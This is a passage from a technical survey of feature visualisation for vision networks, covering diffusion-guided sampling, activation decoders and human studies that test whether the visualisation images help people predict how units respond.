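In early trials the gradient was too weak by the time it reached those vectors. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore gave the search a second goal. For each blank the program remembers the word with the best average activation so far, and it rewards BERT for giving that word a high probability. The loss for a single inner unit is then

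L = −s(x) − Σ log P(remembered word for blank i),

with one term of the sum for each blank. Averaging over all the images a word has produced keeps one lucky image from fixing a bad word in place.

For unit 217, the search might end with the readable phrase "bicycle wheel", and a language model can then write a report from captions of the images. But the phrase leaves out the oranges and the parrots, and nothing in the search directs it toward them once it has found a phrase that activates the unit.

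### From one best image to a distribution

According to Zhou and colleagues, all the searches for high activations share a weakness. In high dimensions, the most probable point of a distribution can look nothing like a typical sample. If every number in an image is independent noise from a bell curve, the most probable image is uniform grey, but samples almost never look like it. With 1,000 numbers, the chance that a sample lies within half the typical distance of uniform grey is below 10⁻⁶¹. An optimised image can be unrepresentative in the same way, even if the penalty describes natural images perfectly.

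They therefore want samples from a whole distribution, the one closest to natural images p in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence among those with an average activation of at least m. To derive its formula, take any β ≥ 0 and define

q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) is the average of exp(βs(x)) over natural images and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of q_β(x)/p(x) and averaging over some other distribution q gives

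KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β · E_q[s] − log Z(β).

A divergence is never negative, and E_q[s] is at least m, so

KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z(β).

If the average activation under q_β is exactly m, then q_β reaches this lower bound. No other distribution can, because KL(q‖q_β) is zero only when q equals q_β. The closest distribution is therefore q(x) ∝ p(x)exp(βs(x)), often called a tilted version of p. As β grows, the average activation rises at a rate equal to the variance of s under q_β, so a simple numerical search can find the right β for any target between the natural average and the maximum.

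In a simplified example, a unit responds to stripes and there are only three kinds of natural image. Landscapes have probability 0.90 and activation 0, striped animals have probability 0.09 and activation 2, and gratings have probability 0.01 and activation 4. At β = 1, the weights are 0.90 for landscapes, 0.09 × e² ≈ 0.67 for striped animals and 0.01 × e⁴ ≈ 0.55 for gratings. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.11, gives the shares in the second row of the table.

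| β | Landscapes | Striped animals | Gratings | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 1.66 |
| 2 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 3.62 |

The steering strength β changes what a unit seems to respond to, even though the unit itself stays the same. Nine samples at β = 1 might be four landscapes, three zebras or tigers and two gratings, and a viewer could conclude that the unit responds to outdoor scenes with animals. At β = 2 nearly all the samples are gratings, and the same viewer would conclude that it responds to printed patterns. The mathematics gives the right β only for a target activation that somebody has already chosen.

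One could also keep every natural image with an activation above 1. That leaves 90% striped animals and 10% gratings, with an average activation of 2.2 and a divergence from p of 2.3. The tilted distribution with the same average has β ≈ 1.2 and a divergence of only 1.5. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average activation, tilting never gives a larger divergence than a threshold, and they treat the smaller divergence as greater interpretability. But 29% of the tilted samples are landscapes, which don't activate the unit at all, so a person trying to guess what the unit responds to might well prefer the thresholded set.

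### Steering each denoising step

To draw samples from q_β, one needs a usable stand-in for p, and a diffusion model can serve as one. Zhou and colleagues call their sampler EnergyDPS. It doesn't need any new training and works as follows:

1. Start from pure noise, x_N.
2. At step i, let the diffusion model estimate the finished image from the current noisy image x_i. Call the estimate x̂₀.
3. Take the ordinary denoising step, which mixes x_i and x̂₀ and adds a little fresh noise. Call the result x′.
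4. Feed x̂₀ to the classifier, compute the activation s(x̂₀), and work out the gradient of this activation with respect to x_i.
5. Set x_{i−1} = x′ + ζ_i · β · ∇s(x̂₀), where ζ_i is the step size, and return to step 2 until the noise is gone.

At each step, the unit's gradient changes the image to increase activation, and the diffusion model makes the image look more like a photograph. Because step 3 adds fresh noise, repeated runs give different images. DiG-IN instead finishes an image before computing a gradient, then starts over with better inputs.

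EnergyDPS only approximates the tilted distribution. An exact sampler would average exp(βs) over every finished image that x_i could still become, then follow the gradient of the logarithm of that average. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of the single estimate x̂₀. Early in the process, this estimate is a blurry blend of many possible images, and the activation for a blend of a zebra and a beach can be very different from the average of the two activations. A separate network could learn the exact correction, but it would need new training for every feature and every β, which is impractical for thousands of features. In the experiments on real images, Zhou and colleagues switched off the push whenever the activation exceeded a preset cap. The approximation worked well in a two-dimensional test with a known p, where the samples stayed closer to p than selected examples or optimised points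 did at each of three activation levels.

The main experiment used DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, and features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. For each of 100 random features, Zhou and colleagues tuned every method to activate the feature about as strongly as the top four ImageNet photographs did, so that no method could look better just by activating the feature less. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic scores of image quality.

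| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

EnergyDPS scored clearly higher than the other methods on QualiCLIP, but almost the same as DiffExplainer on NRQM. In a later layer of the network, its QualiCLIP score was also almost the same as MACO's (0.428 against 0.427), though its NRQM score was still much higher. Raters also found its images clearer.

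Neither score takes the feature into account. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the generator with one trained only on photographs of faces, QualiCLIP fell to 0.479 and NRQM to 6.74, but both were still above MACO's scores. Some of these features appear to respond to candles or wire mesh, which a face generator is poorly suited to producing. A good quality score is therefore weak evidence that an image shows what the feature responds to.

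The trade-off in the worked example also appears with real features. For one feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, Zhou and colleagues drew 2,000 images at each of three strengths. As the average activation rose from 6.2 to 10.3 and then 16.2, the distance from the generator's ordinary output, on a measure similar to FID, rose from 29.7 to 49.5 and then 64.7. For another feature, images at low activations showed green surfaces with painted lines, like a tennis court, often without a ball. Images at high activations always contained a tennis ball, in varied surroundings. The label "tennis ball" would fit the strongest samples but leave out the court. Showing samples from several strengths side by side avoids having to choose a single strength.

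On one high-end graphics card, EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, twice as long as MACO but less than half as long as DiffExplainer. Searching all of ImageNet for the best examples took about 71 minutes, although a single pass could find examples for many features.

### Can a prompt express every feature?

Zhou and colleagues argue that a search over prompts will fail for some features however well it works as a search. A prompt search can reach only those distributions of images that some prompt produces. For any such distribution q with an average activation of at least m, the identity used to derive the tilted distribution gives

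KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β).

The first term on the right is the penalty that every method incurs for reaching the target activation. The second is an extra penalty for using a prompt, and it is zero only if some prompt produces q_β exactly.

Suppose that prompts can produce landscapes and striped animals but no bare gratings, and that the target activation is 2. Only a prompt that produces nothing but striped animals can reach this target, and its divergence is log(1/0.09) ≈ 2.4. The tilted distribution with the same average activation contains roughly a third of each of the three kinds of image and has a divergence of 1.3. The difference of 1.1 arises because no prompt can produce gratings. A viewer who sees only zebras and tigers may well conclude that the unit detects animals.

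The inequality holds for any restricted set of distributions, so experiments are needed to show whether prompts are a severe restriction in practice. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, DiffExplainer's images often drifted to subjects unlike those in the dataset examples or the other methods' images. DEXTER, which must use real words, reached an activation of only 1.4 for a feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns, while the other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues report that DEXTER was often unstable for other features too.

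The evidence against word prompts is therefore stronger than the evidence against soft prompts. DiffExplainer's average activation of 15.34 shows that its soft prompts can activate these features, whatever else the images contain. DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS also differ in both method and generator. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS used a generator trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the images for finding the features. A fairer test would run both methods with the same generator. Prompts work better for a classifier's outputs because the classes already have names.

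### Decoding activations back into an image

A researcher can record all the activations of a layer for a real photograph, instead of looking for an image that activates a unit. If a decoder can generate images that would produce those activations, the researcher can change one feature in the recorded activations, decode them again and compare the images.

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained a decoder that uses a diffusion model to generate images from a classifier's activations. They recorded the last grid of activations before the classifier averages over positions. For ResNet50, this is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. A small network enlarges the grid to the size that the diffusion model uses internally. A trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model then adds corrections to the original, whose weights stay fixed. Training on ImageNet took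 about two days on two graphics cards for each classifier. Many different photographs can lead to nearly the same activations, so the decoder produces a different possible image each time.

To test the decoder, Neukirch and colleagues decoded the activations of 10,000 photographs and fed the resulting images back into the classifier. The median similarity between the original and new activations was 0.40 for ResNet50, and 0.61 and 0.57 for two newer classifiers, ConvNeXt and SwinV2, where 1 would mean the same direction at every position. The classifier's top choice stayed the same for 63%, 76% and 81% of the images, respectively. When the decoder received only the average over the grid, the similarity fell below 0.2 and the top choice stayed the same for less than a quarter of the images, so the positions carry much of the information.

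The decoded images look like photographs, with FID scores between 7 and 12, and those for the newer classifiers closely match the originals even in colour and fine detail. But with a similarity of 0.6, many details may come only from the diffusion model. Neukirch and colleagues also strengthen or weaken a concept in the grid before decoding. The difference between two such images is more informative than either image alone, provided it isn't caused by randomness in the decoder.

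Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, built a method around that kind of comparison. Their decoder is not a diffusion model that starts from noise each time. It directly rebuilds an image from the activations of a vision transformer's patches. Let h be the activations of one patch, f the strength of an SAE feature in it and d the feature's direction. The edited activations are

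h′ = h + (γ − 1) · f · d.

With f = 2, setting γ = 3 adds 4d to the patch, γ = 1 leaves it unchanged, and γ = 0 removes the feature by subtracting 2d. The SAE's reconstruction of h would contain errors in many directions, so Gu and colleagues keep the original h and add only the change in the feature's contribution. They edit only the patches where the feature is strongest, choosing enough to cover at least 80% of its total activation. The edited patches go through the rest of the network before the decoder turns them into an image.

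The method is meant for features whose dataset examples look almost identical. One feature was active on photographs of birds with pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the pose of the tail or to birds in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white without changing its pose. Such differences matter most in collections of similar things, such as hundreds of bird species.

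Gu and colleagues measured the benefit by showing a language model some evidence about a feature and two new photographs that the network represented similarly overall. The model had to pick the photograph that activated the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the share of correct answers for DINOv3 features on a collection of North American birds and on ImageNet. "Edited images" are decoded pictures with the feature turned down and up.

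| Evidence | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongest examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongest examples and edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Edited images raised accuracy for birds by 1.8 points when the model already had both kinds of real example. They helped in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network, all except ImageNet with DINOv3. Adding photographs that barely activate the feature raised accuracy for birds more, by 6.7 points, and doesn't require a generator.

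Gu and colleagues also checked the edits by feeding the decoded images back into the network and measuring the feature again. The feature moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. In the rest, the visible change is poor evidence about the feature.

Results were better for features of the network's summary vector, a single list of activations that describes the whole image. The decoder accepts only patches, so Gu and colleagues traced each summary feature back to the patch features that influence it. They took the gradient of the summary feature with respect to each patch, measured how far it points along each patch feature's direction, and multiplied this by the patch feature's strength to get its contribution. They kept the patch features with the largest contributions and edited the patches along a combination of their directions. The summary feature then moved in the intended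 direction in 87.0% of cases.

Following the plain gradient worked less well: it ruined the image once the edit exceeded about 1% of the total size of the patch activations, whereas the combined direction kept increasing the response up to about 20%. An unrestricted gradient quickly moves the activations outside the range that the decoder can turn into a sensible picture, a familiar problem in activation maximisation. For one feature, the restricted edits gradually changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots. For another, they consistently gave cars taller and brighter headlights.

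### Features inside a diffusion model

The diffusion model can also be the network under study. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimised images for SAE features inside Stable Diffusion. A feature there has no single activation for a given picture, because the model processes each picture many times, at up to 1,000 noise levels. The same feature may be active at several of these levels for different reasons.

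They first recorded the 20 most active features at each noise level across the training images. A feature's activity at a level is the share of cases in which it appears among these 20. They picked up to three peaks in this profile and made a separate image for each one, which keeps the work manageable. Since the model expects a noisy picture at most levels, they could also mix fresh noise into the image before every optimisation step:

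z_noisy = √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε,

where z is the compressed image, ε is random noise and ᾱ runs from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. In theory this should give the model the input it was trained on. In practice it helped some features and not others, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried both versions and kept the better one.

The peaks were an imperfect guide. For a feature that responds to human figures, optimisation reached an activation of 6.7 at the peak where the feature was least often active. At another peak, optimisation reached only 1.8 and produced a plain picture that resembled the starting image. One ordinary channel gave butterfly shapes at the lowest noise level and shapeless noise at its other two peaks. Someone who made an image for only one noise level could have called that channel a butterfly detector or uninterpretable, depending on the level.

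Researchers can also amplify a feature in a generator and see how the images change. Szokalski and Modrzejewski did this by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's activations during denoising. Amplifying the human-figure feature produced mostly uniform grey-blue images, and amplifying a feature that responds to diagonal layouts produced grey-beige strokes. Amplification shows a feature's effect on later steps, whereas optimisation shows what makes the feature active, and the resulting images can look quite different. A researcher who wants to remove human figures from a generator's output would need to know the feature's effect, and the optimised image alone could be misleading.

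## Do the images help people predict what a unit will do?

Someone who understands what unit 217 responds to should be able to predict its activation for a new photograph. Researchers test this with two tasks. In the two-photograph task, a participant studies images that represent a unit and then picks which of two new photographs activates it more. In the occlusion task, both options are copies of one photograph, with a plain square covering a different part of each. Suppose unit 217 responds to wheels and the photograph shows a bicycle on a road. Covering a wheel should lower the unit's activation much more than covering the tarmac, so the participant should pick the copy in which the wheel is still visible. In either task, a participant who guesses will be right half the time.

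### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues used the two-photograph task to test synthetic images from the 2017 recipe, then the standard method. The units were filters in InceptionV1, with activations averaged over all positions. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with image classifiers made predictions for 45 units. Next to the two photographs, they saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They were right 82% of the time when these reference images were synthetic and 92% of the time when they were real photographs. Without reference images, they were right close to 50% of the time. With real photographs, they also gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often sure of them.

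Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, the gap was even wider, with accuracy of 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images, so a single photograph was about as useful as eighteen synthetic images. Laypeople did about as well as experts. Units that the researchers had picked for their clear images were only slightly easier than random ones, so the choice of units does not explain the result.

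The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were also photographs, drawn from the same extremes of the same collection. If the reference photographs for unit 217 all show bicycles in streets, a participant can pick the new street scene without knowing whether the unit responds to wheels or to tarmac. Borowski and colleagues reply that they want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. They add that advocates of synthetic images often claim these show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to, and that such precision should have helped with photographs too. This is a good reply if the goal is to predict responses to ordinary photographs. But participants could choose correctly by matching backgrounds, so the 92% probably overstates how well they understood the units.

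### Do synthetic images isolate causes?

People usually defend synthetic images by saying that they separate what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside it. Dogs' eyes and dogs' faces nearly always appear together in photographs, so dataset examples cannot show which of them a unit responds to, but optimisation selects only for what raises the activation. The occlusion task tests this claim, since someone who knows the cause should be able to predict what happens when it is hidden.

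Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, gave the task to 250 crowd workers, using 18 units from nine layers of InceptionV1. They took photographs that activate a unit strongly and covered each one with a square of 90 by 90 pixels. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest. The workers were split evenly between five conditions:

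- nine synthetic images from the 2017 recipe
- nine strongly activating photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no reference images at all

Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images, 66–67% with each of the other kinds and 60% without images. Only the group without images differed significantly from the rest. Two of the researchers, who certainly understood the task and were paying attention, also did the whole task and scored only 1–6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

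Even the 8 points that synthetic images added are less impressive than they look, because two rules that require no knowledge of the unit are each right 63% of the time. One is to always choose the copy in which the main object is still visible, and the other is to always choose the copy whose square hides the more uniform area.

These results count against the claim that synthetic images give people a better grasp of causes, at least for the 2017 recipe. They also count against the idea that synthetic images and photographs work best together. But the test is too coarse to check the distinction that the defence starts from. InceptionV1 takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so the square covers about a sixth of the picture, and a square that hides a dog's eye will often hide much of its face too. The blurred photographs, which point directly to the important patch, helped no more than the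 others. This suggests that some of the difficulty lay in the test photographs, and accuracy did tend to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

Synthetic images might also reveal triggers that are rare or absent in a collection of photographs. Neither task tests this, because all the test photographs come from an ordinary collection. Suppose unit 217 also responded strongly to a printed pattern that appears in none of them. A synthetic image of the pattern would be correct and potentially important, but it would mislead a participant who had to choose between two street scenes. The support for this part of the defence comes from single cases, such as the generated waffles that helped Augustin and colleagues find a mistake the classifier also made on real photographs. A proper test would require people to predict responses to unusual inputs.

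### Occlusion tests of MACO and VITAL

The experiments from 2020 and 2021 tested an older kind of image on an older network. Fel and colleagues repeated the occlusion task with MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the image at its average in natural images. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. The remaining 174 saw MACO images with transparent areas, MACO images without them, images from the 2017 recipe, or no images. Each person answered 57 questions covering 19 output classes in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer).

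Fel and colleagues first ran a pilot with 42 people, placing the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had. One of the two squares often landed on the background, which made the answer obvious, and even participants who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time. In the main study, they instead put that square on another object or on a different part of the same object.

Compared with no images, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the number of correct answers for each wrong one) by about 2.0 with transparent areas and by about 2.5 without them. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right about 75% or 79% of the time with them. The 2017 images did not help significantly. The two versions of MACO did not differ significantly from each other, so the transparency, which is meant to draw attention to the parts that matter, had no clear benefit.

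This is good evidence that better optimised images can help people where older ones fail. But output classes are an easy case, because anyone who recognises a llama in the MACO image only has to find the copy in which the llama is still visible, whereas unit 217 has no named class to recognise. Fel and colleagues also had no group that saw real photographs, so their study cannot show whether MACO images help as much as photographs do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents the same study, warns that running such tests neuron by neuron may not be advisable, citing work by Elhage and colleagues. If a unit responds to wheels, oranges and parrots, an image of any one of them will prepare a participant for only some of the questions.

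Görgün and colleagues included inner units when they tested VITAL, a method that matches the internal statistics of real images. In their occlusion study, 42 people answered questions about four output classes and nine inner units of ResNet50.

| Images | Output classes | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

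The percentages for inner units fit 120 correct answers out of 126 for VITAL and 112 for MACO, a difference of eight. Görgün and colleagues report no results for people who saw no images, or who saw real photographs. Given the 83% in Fel and colleagues' pilot, participants may have been able to work out most of the answers from the test photographs alone. That would also explain why the 2017 images did so well in this study after adding so little in the earlier ones.

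Görgün and colleagues' larger study, with 58 people, did not test prediction. Participants rated how well images of ten classes matched the class name, and how well images of ten inner units matched the real image patches that activate those units most. VITAL got far more high ratings than the other methods in both parts. For inner units, this is partly because VITAL constructs its images to match the statistics of such patches. In the third part, participants described an image of a class without knowing which class it was, so an attractive picture alone was less likely to score well. A language model then compared their descriptions with the class name. The typical similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. At the fifth percentile, VITAL's images scored about 0.5, while those of the other methods scored about 0.25.

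### Are larger models easier to interpret?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether units are easier to interpret in larger models, which have more units and so might give each one fewer jobs. The nine models they tested ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers in the two-photograph task, covering 767 units.

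When the reference images were real photographs, people's accuracy was around 80% for all nine models, and no newer model did better than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model, and they seemed to help less the more accurate the classifier was. A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples had more useful synthetic images than the ordinary version, as others had predicted, but photographs were far more helpful. People's accuracy dropped sharply when the test photographs produced less extreme activations. People who score 80% on extreme examples may therefore know little about how a unit responds to most photographs.

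Another weakness of the two-photograph task is that people can do better than chance without informative reference photographs. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, at about place 25,000 out of 50,000. These carried almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have been right about half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32.

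Participants were probably working by elimination. They still saw photographs that barely activate the unit, and if those all show corn, a test photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer. This affects comparisons between models. The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline, by about 27 points compared with 23. Borowski and colleagues' participants could have used the same shortcut, and three of them said the weakly activating images were important in their decisions.

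Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks without a wrong option to eliminate. Participants studied an SAE feature through a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click scored 50 if the activation there equaled the average over the photograph and 100 if it was the highest in the photograph. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. An agreement score measured how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were. After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

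Of the six vision transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from unlabelled images, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text.

| Model | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

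ViT-B had higher click and agreement scores than all four newer models, which are about the same size. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between how interpretable a model was and how well it performed on any benchmark they examined, though with only six models they could easily have missed a moderate one. Features were easier to interpret in models where activation is concentrated in small areas of the image, and in models that group things into broad categories as people do. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages concentrated activation, which may be why it did so much better than DINOv2.

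The click scores depend on the heatmaps, which are estimates. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using another heatmap method, the broad order of the models stayed the same. The study supports a comparison between models, but everyone saw all three kinds of evidence together, so it cannot compare ways of representing a feature or show how much the MACO images contributed.

### Rating images for clarity

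All the synthetic images in these tests came from optimisation, not from a diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues studied EnergyDPS, which uses a feature's activation to steer a diffusion model, but they asked people to rate the images rather than make predictions from them. For each of 100 random SAE features in DINOv3, raters saw a grid of four images without knowing which method had made them. They wrote down what the images had in common and rated how clear this was, with 1 meaning they could not really see a shared concept and 4 meaning it was very clear. The raters were four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite.

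Zhou and colleagues report an average human score of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt. The individual scores vary considerably.

| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

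The reported human averages match the scores of only the first three raters. With all four, the averages are 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS still comes first, as it does for every rater, but MACO moves ahead of DiffExplainer. The size of EnergyDPS's lead over MACO depends heavily on one rater, who gave MACO almost the lowest possible score for nearly every feature. Person 1 saw little difference between the two methods. The raters' descriptions were also slightly more alike for EnergyDPS than for the other methods. The study did not include dataset examples, so it is unclear whether the generated images were easier to interpret than ordinary photographs that activate the same features.

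A high rating shows that people see the same thing in the images, but they can all be wrong about the unit. Suppose unit 217 responds to lines radiating from a centre, and a generator makes four sharp pictures of bicycles in streets for it. Every rater might write "bicycles" and give the images a 4 for clarity. If the same people had to choose whether a halved orange or a bicycle frame without wheels activates the unit more, they would wrongly pick the frame. A murky field of lines radiating from dark centres might get a 2 for clarity and still lead them to the orange. Zhou and colleagues adjusted all three methods to activate each feature about equally strongly, so the images do contain something that the feature responds to, but the ratings cannot show whether the raters noticed it.

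In experiments, people's impressions have differed from their performance in both directions. Borowski and colleagues asked participants to rate how intuitive they found the synthetic images for three units, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was near the middle, even though synthetic images helped the same group reach 82% in the prediction task. In Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 had the lowest scores for both clicks and agreement.

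No published study appears to have had people use diffusion-made images of inner units in either the two-photograph task or the occlusion task. The closest experiment, by Gu and colleagues, used decoded images and had a language model rather than a person choose between the two photographs.

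## When does an image misrepresent the unit?

When people study an image of a unit and then predict its responses badly, the image may be at fault. An optimised image can excite unit 217 through a combination of earlier units that photographs rarely activate together. Such an image is accurate about the network but gives a viewer little information about how the network handles a photograph of a bicycle. A generated image can also mislead if the unit responds only to the wheel and the generator has added the street, the rider and the brick wall. These failures need separate tests because an image can have one without the other.

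### Do optimised images take the same route as photographs?

A unit in a late layer gets its activation from units in earlier layers. A photograph of a cat might excite units for fur, ears and whiskers, which then excite the output unit for "cat". If an image optimised for "cat" shows what the network responds to in real cats, it should excite many of the same earlier units. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this expectation on InceptionV1 with images from the 2017 recipe.

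They worked with the last layer, where each unit stands for a named class, so there is no doubt about which photographs a unit should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the test runs through these steps for each one:

1. Record the layer's activations for two images, which gives two long lists of numbers.
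2. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the lists. It compares the order of the numbers instead of their sizes, and is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.
3. Average this correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class (r_same), pairs of photographs from different classes (r_diff), and pairs that combine a photograph with an optimised image for its class (r_opt).
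4. Rescale the result so that the two kinds of photograph pair mark the ends of the scale:

similarity = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

If r_same were 0.30, r_diff 0.20 and r_opt 0.21, the similarity would be 0.1. A similarity of 1 means the optimised cat resembles a photographed cat as much as another photographed cat does, and 0 means it resembles a photographed cat no more than a photographed pizza does.

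Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues warn that even a high value there does not prove that the network processed the images in the same way, because optimising for an output more or less forces the layers just before it to have similar activations. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

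Differences in the earliest layers would matter less, since an optimised image can have strange colours and still show a recognisable cat. The low values in the middle layers are more serious, because some of those layers supposedly respond to parts of objects. These values suggest that the optimised image reaches a high score for "cat" without many of the parts that photographs of cats share, much as the checkerboard produced most of the activation in the 3a + 4b example.

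An unfamiliar subject is not enough to explain why optimised images produce unfamiliar activations. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed r_same and r_diff with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's thousand classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class still resembled each other far more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

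However, both collections consist of photographs, so this control cannot separate the effects of optimisation from the effects of not being a photograph. Testing a clear line drawing of a cat would help. If it also scored near 0 in the middle layers, a low score would be weaker evidence that an image misleads people. The test also counts every unit in a layer, whether or not it contributes to "cat". Photographs of cats have sofas and lawns in common as well as ears, and a good explanation of the "cat" unit might leave out the background. Weighting each unit by its relevance to the output, as VITAL does when it makes images, could address this.

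Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence supports this for the class outputs of one network and one visualisation recipe, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. Testing an inner unit such as 217 would first require deciding which photographs belong to its "class". The unit's dataset examples could serve as that class, but if it responds to wheels, oranges and parrots, two of those examples may have little in common in the earlier layers.

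Someone with access to a network's weights can alter the network so that its feature visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. An auditor who did not train the network should therefore not rely on these images.

### What could a perfect optimum guarantee?

Even perfect optimisation may not let a viewer predict a unit's response to other inputs accurately. Geirhos and colleagues consider a flawless method that finds the inputs with the highest and lowest possible activations and reports both activations. The viewer then has to predict the activation for any other input. Guessing halfway between the two reported activations is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for many kinds of function, no way of reading the images can guarantee a smaller error.

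The proof constructs two functions with the same extremes. Suppose an image shows spokes with strength x between 0 and 1, and a unit has its minimum activation of 0 at x = 0 and its maximum of 6 at x = 1. One such unit could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise steadily to 6, while another could rise to 6 by x = 0.5 and stay there. Perfect visualisations of these units would be identical, but at x = 0.5 one has an activation of 0 and the other has an activation of 6. A viewer therefore cannot tell whether the activation at that point is nearer to the minimum or the maximum. A guess of 3 is wrong by 3 for both units, and any other guess is worse for one of them.

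The table shows what a viewer can reliably predict from the two extremes, depending on what the viewer already knows about the unit's function.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Exact or approximate activation | Whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
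| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low enough |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The guarantee is a little better for convex functions, because the unavoidable error is only a quarter of the range. The "no" for weighted sums is more surprising. If two inputs u and v each lie between 0 and 1, the functions u and 1 − v both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Not every weighted sum has this ambiguity, and a different kind of limit on the input can remove it. If the limit is on overall length, as in the 3a + 4b example, someone who knows that the unit is a weighted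 sum without a constant can recover both weights by multiplying the best input by its activation.

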